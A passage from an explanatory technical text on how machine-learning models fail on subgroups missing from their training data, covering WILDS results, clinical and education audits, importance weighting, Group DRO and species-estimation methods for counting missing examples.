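*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets for testing models on data changes that occur in practice. The table covers five of them, which show the range of results. "Familiar" means the training data covered the hospitals, countries, cameras or years in the test data, and "new" means it did not.

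| What is new | Measure | Familiar | New | Same test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, in finding wheat heads | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| Countries, in estimating wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Years, in classifying land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| A hospital, in detecting tumours in tissue | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
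| Cameras, in identifying wild animals | Macro F1, an average score over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |

The last column shows how far each comparison isolates the effect of absence. For wheat, wealth and land use, the researchers trained a second model with some training images replaced by images from the new countries or years. They tested both models on the same kind of images, so these comparisons are close to deletion experiments in reverse. The second wheat model did much better, which shows that the wheat in the new countries wasn't simply harder to detect.

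The hospital comparison lacks this control. The 93.2% comes from tissue images from the training hospitals and the 70.3% from another hospital, whose images may be harder. The results at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The camera comparison is less worrying because the researchers randomly divided many cameras between training and testing, so the two sets of photographs should be about equally difficult.

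In the land use dataset, every region appears in both the training and test data, but the training images are from before 2013 and the test images are from 2016 onwards. Accuracy differed between regions only on the later images. A developer who compared Africa with the Americas on older images could therefore have concluded that the model was equally accurate in both.

The researchers chose datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy and rejected others where a real change in the data made little difference, so these figures do not show the effect of a typical change of place or population. The models also date from 2020, which makes the table more useful as a historical baseline than as a guide to current systems.

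### Attributes that never appear in training

Yang and colleagues give a formal definition of the problem of unseen subgroups, which they call *attribute generalization*. They divide each input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes such as colour or background. An attribute value a is unseen if

P_train(a | y, core features) = 0 but P_test(a | y, core features) > 0.

White is such a value for dogs in the running example. Their term for under-representation is *attribute imbalance*.

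A comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets used over 10,000 trained models. Three of the datasets test attribute generalization. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 76.8% on ImageNetBG, which tests nine classes of object against changed backgrounds. It was 35.0% on NICO++, which has 60 classes in six kinds of setting, with some combinations missing from training. It was 27.7% on Living17, which tests 17 classes of animal on varieties left out of training. Random guessing on Living17 would give about 6%.

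These figures don't measure how much the missing attributes hurt performance, because the comparison doesn't include the same models trained with those attributes restored. The worst group in NICO++ could also be one that appeared in training. The available algorithms helped little. The best of them improved on ordinary training by 1.4 points on ImageNetBG, 3.0 on NICO++ and 5.4 on Living17. Balancing the data when training the final classifier helped considerably with shortcuts and rare classes, but didn't help with unseen attributes.

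*Compositional Risk Minimization* later continued this line of work with deletion experiments. Several of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used contained every group in both training and testing, so the researchers had to delete a group from the training data to test how models perform on a missing group.

### What pre-training repairs

The models in those deletion experiments were all pre-trained, ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text, but BERT still scored 0.0% on its worst group in MultiNLI. The ordinary text used to pre-train BERT must have included many contradictions without negation words, yet BERT still learned a rule from the fine-tuning data that failed on them.

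More varied pre-training helps. Yang and colleagues compared image models pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K and the still larger SWAG, and found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with each step. BERT and ResNet-50 are small by the standards of 2026, so the deletion experiments may overstate the losses in a current model. However, the trend for image models covers several kinds of shift and does not measure how much of the loss from an absent group remains.

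*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) distinguishes failures caused by extrapolating beyond the training data from failures caused by bias within it. Its experiments, on a simple logistic regression and on real and artificial distribution shifts, suggest that pre-training can help with extrapolation but does not correct dataset bias. The white dog in the worked example involves both problems, so pre-training that favoured shape helped only until fine-tuning on the biased photographs outweighed it.

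If pre-training handles extrapolation, a developer may need only a small fine-tuning set, which does not have to be diverse. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* points out that removing the bias from a small set may be practical even when removing it from a large one is not. For cats and dogs, the small set could be a few hundred photographs in which colour does not predict the label, even if some breeds are missing.

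Pre-training also makes it harder to establish that a subgroup was missing from a model's training data. Living17 takes its images from ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet has already trained on the animals that the Living17 training set leaves out. A good score from such a network would show that it retained something useful from pre-training, but not that it could classify an animal it had never trained on. When a model is pre-trained on a vast and partly undisclosed collection, outside researchers may be unable to tell whether a good score reflects earlier training on the left-out subgroups or an ability to handle new ones.

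The difficulty is greater for a language or dialect that may be missing from the pre-training data itself. A deletion experiment would require pre-training the model twice, once with the dialect and once without. Comparing accuracy across dialects in a finished model takes much less computation, but this kind of audit cannot show that a dialect's absence from the data caused any accuracy gap.

### Audits of finished systems

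In two audits, a group's share of the training data was a poor guide to its error rate. Raumanns and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues of a skin cancer classifier approved for sale. Its training data came mostly from men, but the study found no statistically significant difference in performance between the sexes on a balanced test set. In a 2023 study by Klingenberg and colleagues, a network trained on equal numbers of men and women to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans did markedly better on women.

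Other audits do find that models perform worse on groups with less training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a chest X-ray model by age and sex on three public datasets. The model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and consistently worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in training. The shortage of data could explain this, but disease may also look different at different ages. All the age groups appeared in training, so the results don't directly measure errors on absent groups.

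An audit can also miss a subgroup because nobody recorded who belongs to it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, note that hospitals often use imaging models without the records of patients, equipment and image quality that a subgroup audit needs. Even good records may not be enough. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model trained on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. An audit by recorded characteristics found only slight differences between subgroups, so the researchers then searched for subgroups in the model's internal representation of the images, which a later section covers.

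### Confident errors about students

Accuracy does not measure how confident a model was in its wrong answers. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, counted confident errors by models that predict which students will fail a course. Instructors can use such predictions to decide whom to help. The study covered three university courses with 147 to 292 students each and three open online courses with 2,423 to 18,702 each. The models used records of how students watched videos and answered quizzes, and an error counted as confident if the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.75.

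Confident errors affected about 2% of students in an online course on signal processing (more than 300 people) and about 4% in one on household water treatment (roughly 100 people). Confident errors were more common in the university courses. In those courses, a recurrent neural network made more confident errors than uncertain predictions, while a random forest (a collection of decision trees) of similar accuracy more often gave an uncertain prediction. Someone choosing a model by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

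Galici and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented student who is struggling with mathematics and spends little time on the course videos. Most students in the training data already knew the material, and those who skipped the videos usually passed. The model therefore confidently predicts a pass, the instructor offers no help and the student fails. The case is plausible, but they did not observe instructors being misled this way, or show that the students whose outcomes were wrongly predicted belonged to groups missing from the training data. Gender and place of origin explained little of the error, which may have come from a missing variable, such as prior knowledge, rather than a missing group of students.

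The study also surveyed 112 education researchers out of 1,721 invited. After seeing an example of a pass-or-fail predictor, 73% said they would not trust it in their classrooms. The questionnaire then described alerts, with explanations, for students at risk of a confident error, and 79% disagreed that these would make them trust the predictions less. But such alerts may be hard to build, because Galici and colleagues found that students' behaviour and demographics explained too little of the variation in confident errors to recommend a second model as a detector.

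## Reweighting the training data and where it stops working

Ordinary training counts every example equally. *Importance weighting* instead multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability at deployment to its probability in training. If collectors took only a fifth as many examples of a group as they should have, each of those examples counts five times. On average this correction is exact for a group that is rare in the training data, but it can't correct for an absent group because there are no examples to weight.

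### Deriving the weights

Let p_train(x, y) and p_deploy(x, y) be the probabilities of a case in training and at deployment, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a model f on that case. The developer wants a low average loss at deployment, which statisticians call the *risk*:

R(f) = Σ p_deploy(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

The sum runs over every case that can occur at deployment. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x, y) gives

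R(f) = Σ p_train(x, y) × [p_deploy(x, y) / p_train(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so the developer can estimate it from training examples. But this step divides by p_train(x, y), so that must be above zero for every case that can occur at deployment. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both distributions and cancels, leaving w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), which doesn't involve the labels.

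Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, and a model has an average loss of 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. If the training set is 90% A and 10% B, the unweighted loss is only 0.13. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, and the weighted loss is

0.9 × 0.556 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

If the training set contains no B at all, the weight for A is 0.5/1 = 0.5 and the weighted loss is 0.05, because B's contribution of 0.20 has disappeared. The weight for B would be 0.5/0, but the program reports no error because it only computes weights for groups in the training set. Some programs rescale the weights to average 1, which makes the weighted loss 0.1, the same as the loss on A alone.

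### The bias correction theorem

Zadrozny derives the same correction using a selection variable s, which equals 1 for cases that enter the collection. If selection depends only on the features x, each selected case gets the weight P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x). The proof shows that the weighted average loss over the selected cases equals the average loss over the whole population.

1. The weighted average over selected cases is Σ ℓ(f(x), y) × [P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)] × P(x, y | s = 1). The division requires P(s = 1 | x) to be above zero.
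2. By Bayes' rule, P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) × P(x, y) / P(s = 1). Substituting this makes the two P(s = 1) terms cancel.
3. Because selection depends on the features alone, P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x), which cancels with the denominator of the weight. If the selection probability were zero, this would be 0/0.
4. The result is Σ ℓ(f(x), y) × P(x, y), the average loss over the population. It covers the whole population only if every x had some chance of selection, since cases with no chance were never in the first sum.

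Zadrozny tested the correction on records of people who had donated to a charity. Donors at the four lower income levels had a 0.3 chance of selection and those at the four higher levels 0.9, for an overall rate of 0.6. Dividing the overall rate by each group's rate gave weights of 2 and 0.67. Across 1,000 biased samples, the uncorrected average donation was consistently higher than the full-data average of 15.62, because richer people gave more. The corrected averages centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more between samples.

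Zadrozny argues that the correction matters more for evaluating a model than for training it. Some methods, such as logistic regression, can learn the right relation from a biased sample, but an average loss always depends on the mix of cases in the test set. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* applies the same weights when comparing models on held-out data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reports that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error in theory, but also cites experiments in which weighted estimates consistently understated the error.

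### Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

Developers rarely know the selection probabilities, but under covariate shift they can estimate the weights from inputs alone, such as unlabelled photographs that users have submitted.

One way is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, show that its output gives the weight directly:

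w(x) = (number of training inputs / number of deployment inputs) × (1 / P(training | x) − 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, 900 from A and 100 from B, and 1,000 deployment inputs split evenly between the two. Of the 600 B inputs in the combined data, 100 came from training, so P(training | B) is 1/6 and the weight is 6 − 1 = 5. For A, P(training | A) is 900/1,400 and the weight is 0.556. These weights match the earlier values, and computing them did not require estimating either distribution separately. If B is absent from training, P(training | B) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Bickel and colleagues state that the training distribution must cover the entire support of the deployment distribution.

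Sometimes the developer has the rejected cases instead of a deployment sample. Bickel and colleagues give the example of a lender who knows whether past borrowers repaid but has only applications from the people it refused. A classifier can then estimate each applicant's chance of receiving a loan, which is used to weight the repayment records. If the lender refused everyone below a certain income, that chance is zero for those applicants, and they have no repayment records to weight.

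Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, choose the weights directly. Their method, *kernel mean matching*, looks for weights β that give the m training inputs the same average features as the n deployment inputs:

minimise ‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖

Each weight must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and the weights must average about 1. The function Φ turns an input into a large set of derived features. Matching the raw features would equalise only simple averages, such as average colour. With a suitable Φ, two distributions with the same average Φ must be identical, so a perfect match yields the true importance weights. This again requires that every input possible in deployment also be possible in training.

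If group B is absent, kernel mean matching still returns a full set of weights for the examples of A. The two averages then can't match perfectly. A developer could look for the remaining gap, but a small one is hard to interpret because samples of limited size never match exactly, as Huang and colleagues point out.

### What happens as the subgroup shrinks

If B's share of the training data, q, is above zero, the weighted loss in the two-group example is 0.25 on average. But as q falls, the estimate depends on fewer heavily weighted examples and becomes less precise. A standard measure of this drop in precision is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Here it equals 4q(1 − q) times the number of training examples.

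| Share of B in training | Examples of B in 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | 1,000 |

A developer cannot use this measure to detect an absent group. With no B in the data, as in the last row, every example has the same weight and the effective sample size rises back to 1,000.

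At 0.1%, a random collection of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing no B examples, which gives a weighted loss of 0.05, and about the same chance of containing exactly one, which gives the correct 0.25. With two or more, the weighted loss is at least 0.45. The weighted loss is correct on average over many collections, but a developer has only one collection.

Huang and colleagues found a similar limitation in kernel mean matching. Their error bound depends on the ratio of the largest weight squared to the number of training examples. If the largest weight grows a hundredfold, the same guarantee requires ten thousand times as many examples.

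A common response is to temper the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ makes the estimate more stable but corrects less of the shift (*Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, 2026). In the two-group example with 0.1% B, λ = 0.5 reduces B's weight from 500 to about 22 and raises the effective sample size from 4 to about 530. But B then accounts for only 3% of the total weight, when it should account for half.

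Weights can also grow without limit even when no group is missing. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 while deployment inputs cluster near 0 with density −log(x). The weight, which is the ratio of deployment density to training density, tends to infinity as x approaches 0. They first estimate a *relative* ratio, which divides the deployment density by a mixture of the two densities and therefore cannot exceed a fixed limit. They then cap this estimate and convert it back to the ordinary ratio.

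They prove that regression with these weights converges at close to the best possible rate if the true ratio is rarely large and there is plenty of unlabelled data. In the least smooth case their theorem covers, ten times as many labelled examples require a hundred times as many unlabelled ones. The theorem extends reweighting to very rare cases, but not to cases missing from the training data. If the collection has no white dogs, the relative ratio for a white dog is still finite, but there is no training photograph to apply that weight to.

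### Errors in the weights

Estimated weights contain errors, which affect the trained model. Cortes and colleagues analysed this for methods in which a small change to the weights makes only a small change to the loss on any case, such as kernel ridge regression. They group similar inputs into clusters and estimate each cluster's selection probability from the share of its members that have labels. In their bound, the gap in risk between a model trained with these weights and one trained with perfect weights grows roughly with

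B² × √(log m′ / n₀)

Here B is the largest inverse selection probability, m′ is the number of distinct training inputs, and n₀ is how many times the rarest of these inputs occurs in the unlabelled data. If the lowest selection probability falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, B² rises from 100 to 1,000,000. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound is infinite when that probability is zero.

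Cortes and colleagues also compared methods on nine regression datasets, using sampling biases for which perfect weights made the most difference. The cluster weights reduced the error on all nine, while kernel mean matching reduced it on five and increased it on four. On one housing dataset, the normalised squared error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with perfect weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, kernel mean matching, always improved on unweighted training. The difference may be due to the method's settings, which are hard to tune because it gives no weights for held-out examples.

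Reweighting by cluster can introduce another error when a subgroup is missing from the labelled data. Suppose a developer groups pet photographs by colour, and the "not black" cluster contains labelled white cats and unlabelled white dogs. Because only a small share of the cluster's photographs have labels, reweighting gives those photographs more weight, and all of them show cats. The cluster's total weight then looks correct, even though the weight that should go to dogs goes to cats.

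### Four relations between the supports

In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove when the weighted loss equals the true risk and when it does not. They distinguish four relations between the training and deployment supports. The pet examples here are illustrations.

| Relation | Example | Expected weighted loss |
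|---|---|---|
| The supports are equal | White dogs are rare in the collection | Equals the risk |
| Training support is wider | The collection also has hairless cats, which never appear at deployment | Equals the risk |
| Deployment support is wider | The collection has no white dogs | Below the risk |
| The supports partly overlap | The collection has hairless cats but no white dogs | Below the risk |

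Training cases that never occur at deployment do no harm because their weight is zero. If deployment includes cases that training cannot produce, the weighted loss is below the risk for every model. To prove this, Fang and colleagues split the risk into the loss on cases inside the training support and the loss on cases outside it. The first part equals the weighted loss, and the second is above zero because those cases occur at deployment and the loss on each is positive. In the two-group example, the parts are 0.05 and 0.20.

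The proof requires a loss that is always positive. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, meets this condition as long as the model's scores are finite. A simple count of errors does not, because a model might label every missing case correctly, and the weighted error rate would then equal the true one.

A model can still be good when its weighted loss is below the risk. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares arranged two by two, where the training data come only from the two squares on the left. The upper left square is red and the lower left is blue. If the squares on the right follow the same pattern, a model that extends the boundary straight across gets every point right. If the colours on the right are reversed, the same model is right half the time. Every training point has a weight of 1/2 in both cases, so weighting does not change the boundary.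 The first arrangement resembles the ginger cats that the colour rule labels correctly, and the second resembles the white dogs.

Some newer methods learn the weights by checking the model against a small labelled sample from deployment. Fang and colleagues note that these methods have a similar problem, because the model still trains only on the original examples. They also warn that standard tests for a difference between two datasets can't show whether the supports differ, because the tests come out positive for any shift. Their remedy, covered in a later section, adds labelled cases from outside the training support.

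### Weighting the cats and dogs

In the worked example, every training animal pushes the model's weights for colour and shape in the direction (2, 1). Importance weighting multiplies each push by a positive number. The sum of these pushes still points along (2, 1), so training from zero always produces k(2, 1), and the white dog still scores 3k towards "cat". No choice of positive weights can change this. They affect only how fast k grows. (If the model had an intercept, favouring one class would shift every animal's score by the same amount, but the balance between colour and shape would stay the same.)

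The result changes if the collection has even a few white dogs and black cats. Each of these pushes the model in the direction (−2, 1), towards shape and away from colour. With importance weights that make all four kinds of animal count equally, the pushes on colour cancel and only the push towards shape remains, so the model relies on shape from the first step. Without the weights, it at first relies mostly on colour and turns to shape only once the common animals have little loss left.

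Importance weights change how training proceeds but not the rule the model finally learns. Given enough training, both versions learn the shape rule, because it has the largest margin once all four kinds are present.

### Why the weights fade in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed a similar effect in neural networks. Without regularisation, the importance weights had less and less influence as training went on, across a variety of networks, tasks and datasets. To explain this, they drew on the theorem about maximum-margin rules from the earlier section on confidence. Such a rule depends on where the training examples lie, which does not change when an example is repeated or reweighted.

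*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect of importance weights fades once a network separates the training data. According to Kimura and Hino, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, restore part of the effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when reweighting still affects a network large enough to fit all its data.

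Reweighting the training data can therefore work for a deep network if the developer stops training early or regularises. Choosing when to stop requires held-out examples of the rare group, since average accuracy may keep improving after the benefit to that group fades.

### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting aims at the average loss at deployment, so a group that is rare there will still count for little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, instead trains the model to minimise its highest average loss on any group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the objective as

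minimise over models h: the maximum over known groups G of R_G(h)

where R_G(h) is the model's average loss on group G. In the two-group example, training would concentrate on B until its loss was no longer the higher of the two. The developer doesn't need to know how common each group is at deployment, but must know which examples belong to which group. If B is absent, there are no examples from which to estimate its loss, and the maximum covers A alone.

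A group can also be in the data without anyone having identified it. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that however a population is divided into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the objective has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is optimal for the remaining groups does worse on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model. They stress that this doesn't mean every omitted group suffers.

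In their experiments, protecting some groups often helped others. In toxic comment detection, with group labels for only one identity category at a time, worst-group accuracy over all identities was 48.0% with ordinary training and between 62.9% and 66.7% with Group DRO, depending on the labelled category. On chest X-rays, with only race or only sex known, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to about 70%. All the groups had training examples, so these gains are weak evidence of how the method would work for absent groups.

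Other ways of rebalancing made results worse. Resampling to balance the classes evens out the outcomes in a dataset but doesn't correct the selection of patients. On records of heart patients, with age as the only known attribute, it cut worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 35.4%.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. It holds out a fifth of the training data, gives more weight to examples whose true label the model gave a low probability, and learns a small correction to the model's scores. On celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 82.8%. But they note that the method assumes the relevant failures occur in the held-out data. With the original cats and dogs, the model classifies every held-out animal correctly and with the same confidence, so every example would get the same weight.

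### Where reweighting is the right tool

Reweighting suits a subgroup that is rare but has enough examples to keep the effective sample size reasonable. It is most useful when the model is too simple to represent the true relation between features and label. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain that a model capable of representing the relation can learn it from either the training or the target distribution, given enough data. A model that is too simple will be wrong for some inputs, and the weights determine where it fits best.

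Huang and colleagues, for example, fitted straight lines to data from the curve y = −x + x³, with training inputs centred on 0.5 and deployment inputs centred on 0. With unlimited data, the best line has a slope of +0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the deployment inputs, so ordinary training gets the direction of the trend wrong. Correct weights recover the deployment line because the training inputs include plenty of values near 0.

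Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the argument to flexible models, which may also be unable to represent the true relation. A model that can produce only smooth curves, for example, can't represent a sudden jump. They also show that capping the largest weights at a well-chosen level can speed up learning. When the model can represent the relation, weighting may only add noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly distinguishes relevant shifts, which bias the model if ignored, from irrelevant ones, where weighting increases the model's risk. For example, if photographs of cats and dogs at deployment differ from the training photographs only in their borders, weighting to match the borders wastes data without improving classification.

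Reweighting also helps with evaluation, even for models that need no correction in training. If a test set has 100 examples of B and the developer knows B's share of the population, weighting the examples to match that share gives a better estimate of average performance with almost no extra work.

The census undercounts in the first section can be corrected with small weights. If a count misses 3.3% of a group, giving each counted person a weight of 1.034 restores the group's total with little loss of precision. But this assumes that the missing people resemble those who were counted, when they may differ in the ways that kept them out of the count.

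## Estimating and synthesising missing examples from overlapping data sources

Reweighting needs some information about deployment, such as unlabelled inputs from users. Chung and colleagues try to correct a training set without any such information, using the duplicates that developers normally discard. Training sets often combine several overlapping sources, such as lists submitted by different crowdworkers, so the same example can appear more than once. If most examples appear only once, another source would probably add many new ones, but if most appear several times, the sources have probably supplied nearly everything they can.

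The method estimates how many examples are missing and from which part of the data. It then gives more weight to existing examples in that part or generates artificial ones there. Developers have to count repeated examples before they remove duplicates. The method can't be used on a dataset from a single source that lists each example once, because there are no repeats to count.

### Counting examples that no source recorded

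Ecologists surveying species have a similar problem. They catch some species many times and others once, and want to know how many they missed. The statistical methods for this are called *species estimation*. Chung's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Data Exploration* (2019), explains the two formulas it uses.

Let n be the number of records including duplicates, c the number of distinct examples, and fᵢ the number of examples that appear exactly i times. Examples that appear once are *singletons*, and there are f₁ of them. The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good developed from work with Alan Turing, is

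C = 1 − f₁/n

C is the *coverage*, the estimated probability that the next record will repeat an example already in the collection.

Suppose several crowdworkers submit 100 records of technology companies. The records name 60 distinct companies, of which 40 appear once, 10 twice and 10 four times. Coverage is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, so the next record has an estimated 40% chance of naming a new company.

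If workers were equally likely to name any company, 60 companies with 60% of the probability would imply a total of 60/0.6 = 100. But workers name famous companies more often than obscure ones. The companies still unseen are mostly obscure, so it takes more than 40 of them to make up the remaining 40%. The Chao92 estimator adds a correction for this:

N = c/C + [n(1 − C)/C] × γ²

The term γ² measures how unequal the probabilities are. It is the squared coefficient of variation, estimated from the repeats:

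γ² = (c/C) × Σ i(i − 1)fᵢ / [n(n − 1)] − 1, or zero if this is negative

In the example, singletons add nothing to the sum because i − 1 is zero. The companies seen twice add 2 × 10 = 20 and those seen four times add 12 × 10 = 120, which makes 140. Then γ² = 100 × 140/9,900 − 1 = 0.414, and

N = 100 + 66.7 × 0.414 = about 128

This gives an estimate of about 68 missing companies. The 60 known companies are less than half of the estimated total, even though they would be expected to make up 60% of another contributor's submissions.

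### How reliable the count is

Both formulas assume that each record is drawn independently from the same population, with repeats allowed. Real sources don't quite fit this assumption, because a worker normally lists each company only once. Chung argues that many small sources together approximate it well enough, and found in simulations that five sources were often sufficient. The sources must not copy from one another, and they should contribute similar numbers of records.

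One very productive contributor can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the population really contains 128 companies, and a new worker submits all of them. The collection is now complete, but because 68 companies appear exactly once, Chao92 estimates a total of about 202, which implies that 74 are still missing. Chung had this problem when asking crowdworkers for the economic output of each American state. One worker supplied almost all the early answers, which distorted the Chao92 estimates until the collection reached about 100 records.

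Chung developed an alternative that simulates each source separately and looks for the population size that best explains the observed repeats. It worked better in the case of the productive worker. In other experiments, however, its estimates tended to equal the number of examples already observed, implying that none were missing.

The estimates can be accurate when the sources are balanced. Chung used 500 crowdsourced answers, costing about $50, to estimate total employment in the American technology sector. The best Chao92-based method gave 4.05 million, 2.6% above the Pew Research Center's figure of 3.95 million. However, an estimate of total employment can miss many small firms and still be close, because the largest companies employ many of the people and crowd workers name those companies early. The same omissions would be a bigger problem for a classifier that has to work on small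 firms.

Small collections also give weak guarantees. According to a bound that Chung cites, the total probability of the unseen examples is, with 99% confidence, at most

f₁/n + 4.56 × √(ln 300 / n)

For the 100 company records, the bound is 0.40 + 1.09 = 1.49, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. With 10,000 records and the same share of singletons, the bound falls to 0.51.

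Better estimators can reduce the noise. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a genetic algorithm to search for a formula suited to each sample, and the resulting estimates had roughly 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. But these formulas also use only the sample, so they can't detect a fault in how records got into the sources.

Chung recommends the Chao92-based method only when estimated coverage is above 40% and enough sources contribute evenly. Good was more pessimistic in 1953, in a passage Chung quotes: "I don't believe it is usually possible to estimate the number of species". Good thought one could usually hope for no more than a lower bound, because a population may contain a very large number of extremely rare species.

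### From a count to a corrected training set

A developer needs to know which kinds of company to add, not just that 68 are missing, so Chung and colleagues divide the data into ranges, or *buckets*, and estimate the number missing from each. They define the buckets by a single feature because Chao92 doesn't handle several at once. Their first choice is the feature most strongly correlated with the label, but a developer can instead use the one that varies most.

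Suppose the developer divides the 60 companies by size.

| Bucket | Seen once | Seen twice | Seen four times | Coverage | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0.42 | 112 | 76 |
| Large companies | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.77 | 35 | 11 |
| All, undivided | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 128 | 68 |

Dividing the records into buckets suggests that most of the missing companies are small. It also raises the estimated number missing from 68 to 87, although the records are the same. Narrower buckets show more precisely where examples are missing, but each contains fewer records for estimating how many.

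Chung shows that splitting equally likely examples evenly can raise the Chao92 total but never lower it, so some of the increase may be an artefact of splitting. To deal with this, Chung uses *dynamic bucketing* for totals such as the number of employees. The algorithm starts with one bucket and tries every possible split point. It keeps a split only if the split lowers the estimated contribution of the missing examples to the total, then repeats the process on the new buckets.

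For example, suppose each small company has 10 employees and each large one has 1,000. The 60 known companies average 406 employees, so without buckets the estimate is that the 68 missing companies employ about 27,450 people. With two buckets, the estimate is that 76 small and 11 large companies are missing, and that they employ about 11,450 people. The algorithm keeps this split because treating the missing companies as average ones exaggerated their size, even though the split raises the estimated number of missing companies.

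This rule is designed to err towards low estimates. It suits data whose sources tend to miss examples with small values, such as small companies. When Chung simulated skewed data in which rarely listed examples could have any value, every estimator gave too low a result.

Chao92 divides by a bucket's coverage, which is zero when every example in the bucket is a singleton. This is a problem for very rare subgroups. If the sources contain three white dogs, each listed once, the developer can't estimate from those three records alone how many white dogs are missing. Merging them with more common animals makes the calculation possible, but the result is then an estimate for the whole merged group.

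Chung and colleagues offer two ways to use the estimates for each bucket. The simpler one weights each existing example by the estimated number of examples missing from its bucket. In the company data, a small company would get a weight of 76 and a large one a weight of 11.

That is a much stronger correction than importance weighting would make. After the developer removes duplicates, the data contain 36 of an estimated 112 small companies and 24 of an estimated 35 large ones. If every company is equally likely to occur at deployment, the weights should be proportional to 112/36 = 3.1 for small companies and 35/24 = 1.5 for large ones, a ratio of about two to one. Weighting by the missing number alone doesn't account for how many examples the bucket already has. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may be inaccurate and aren't necessarily the best weights.

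The other approach generates new examples, in this case 76 small companies and 11 large ones. *Kernel density* sampling fits a smooth distribution to the examples in a bucket and draws new ones from it. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, this amounts to picking an existing example at random and adding a little noise to its features.

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, interpolates between examples instead. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, write it as

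new example = x + w(x′ − x)

Here x is a random existing example, x′ is one of its nearest neighbours (usually one of the nearest five), and w is a random number between 0 and 1, so the new example lies on the straight line between two real ones. For classification, Chung and colleagues apply their procedure to each label separately, so a new example made from dogs is labelled "dog".

The synthesised examples are deliberately kept close to existing ones to limit the damage from bad guesses, but this also limits how much they can differ from the training data.

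### What the experiments found

Chung and colleagues published their paper in 2018 and revised it in 2019, with partly different experiments. Both versions report test error and *generalisation error*, which is the test error minus the training error. When the generalisation error is small, developers can use the training error to predict the error on new cases, but the model isn't necessarily better. A model with a training error of 4 and a test error of 4 has a generalisation error of 0, yet it is no more accurate on new cases than one with a training error of 2 and a test error of 4.

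This difference matters for the Auto MPG experiment, in which models predicted the fuel consumption of cars. The researchers drew most of the training examples from one of the dataset's three locations and tested on all three, repeating this 20 times. Weighting did worst, with a much higher test error than no correction. In the 2018 version, synthetic examples left the test error about the same, while kernel density sampling reduced the generalisation error. The results in the revised version also favour kernel density sampling and place weighting last.

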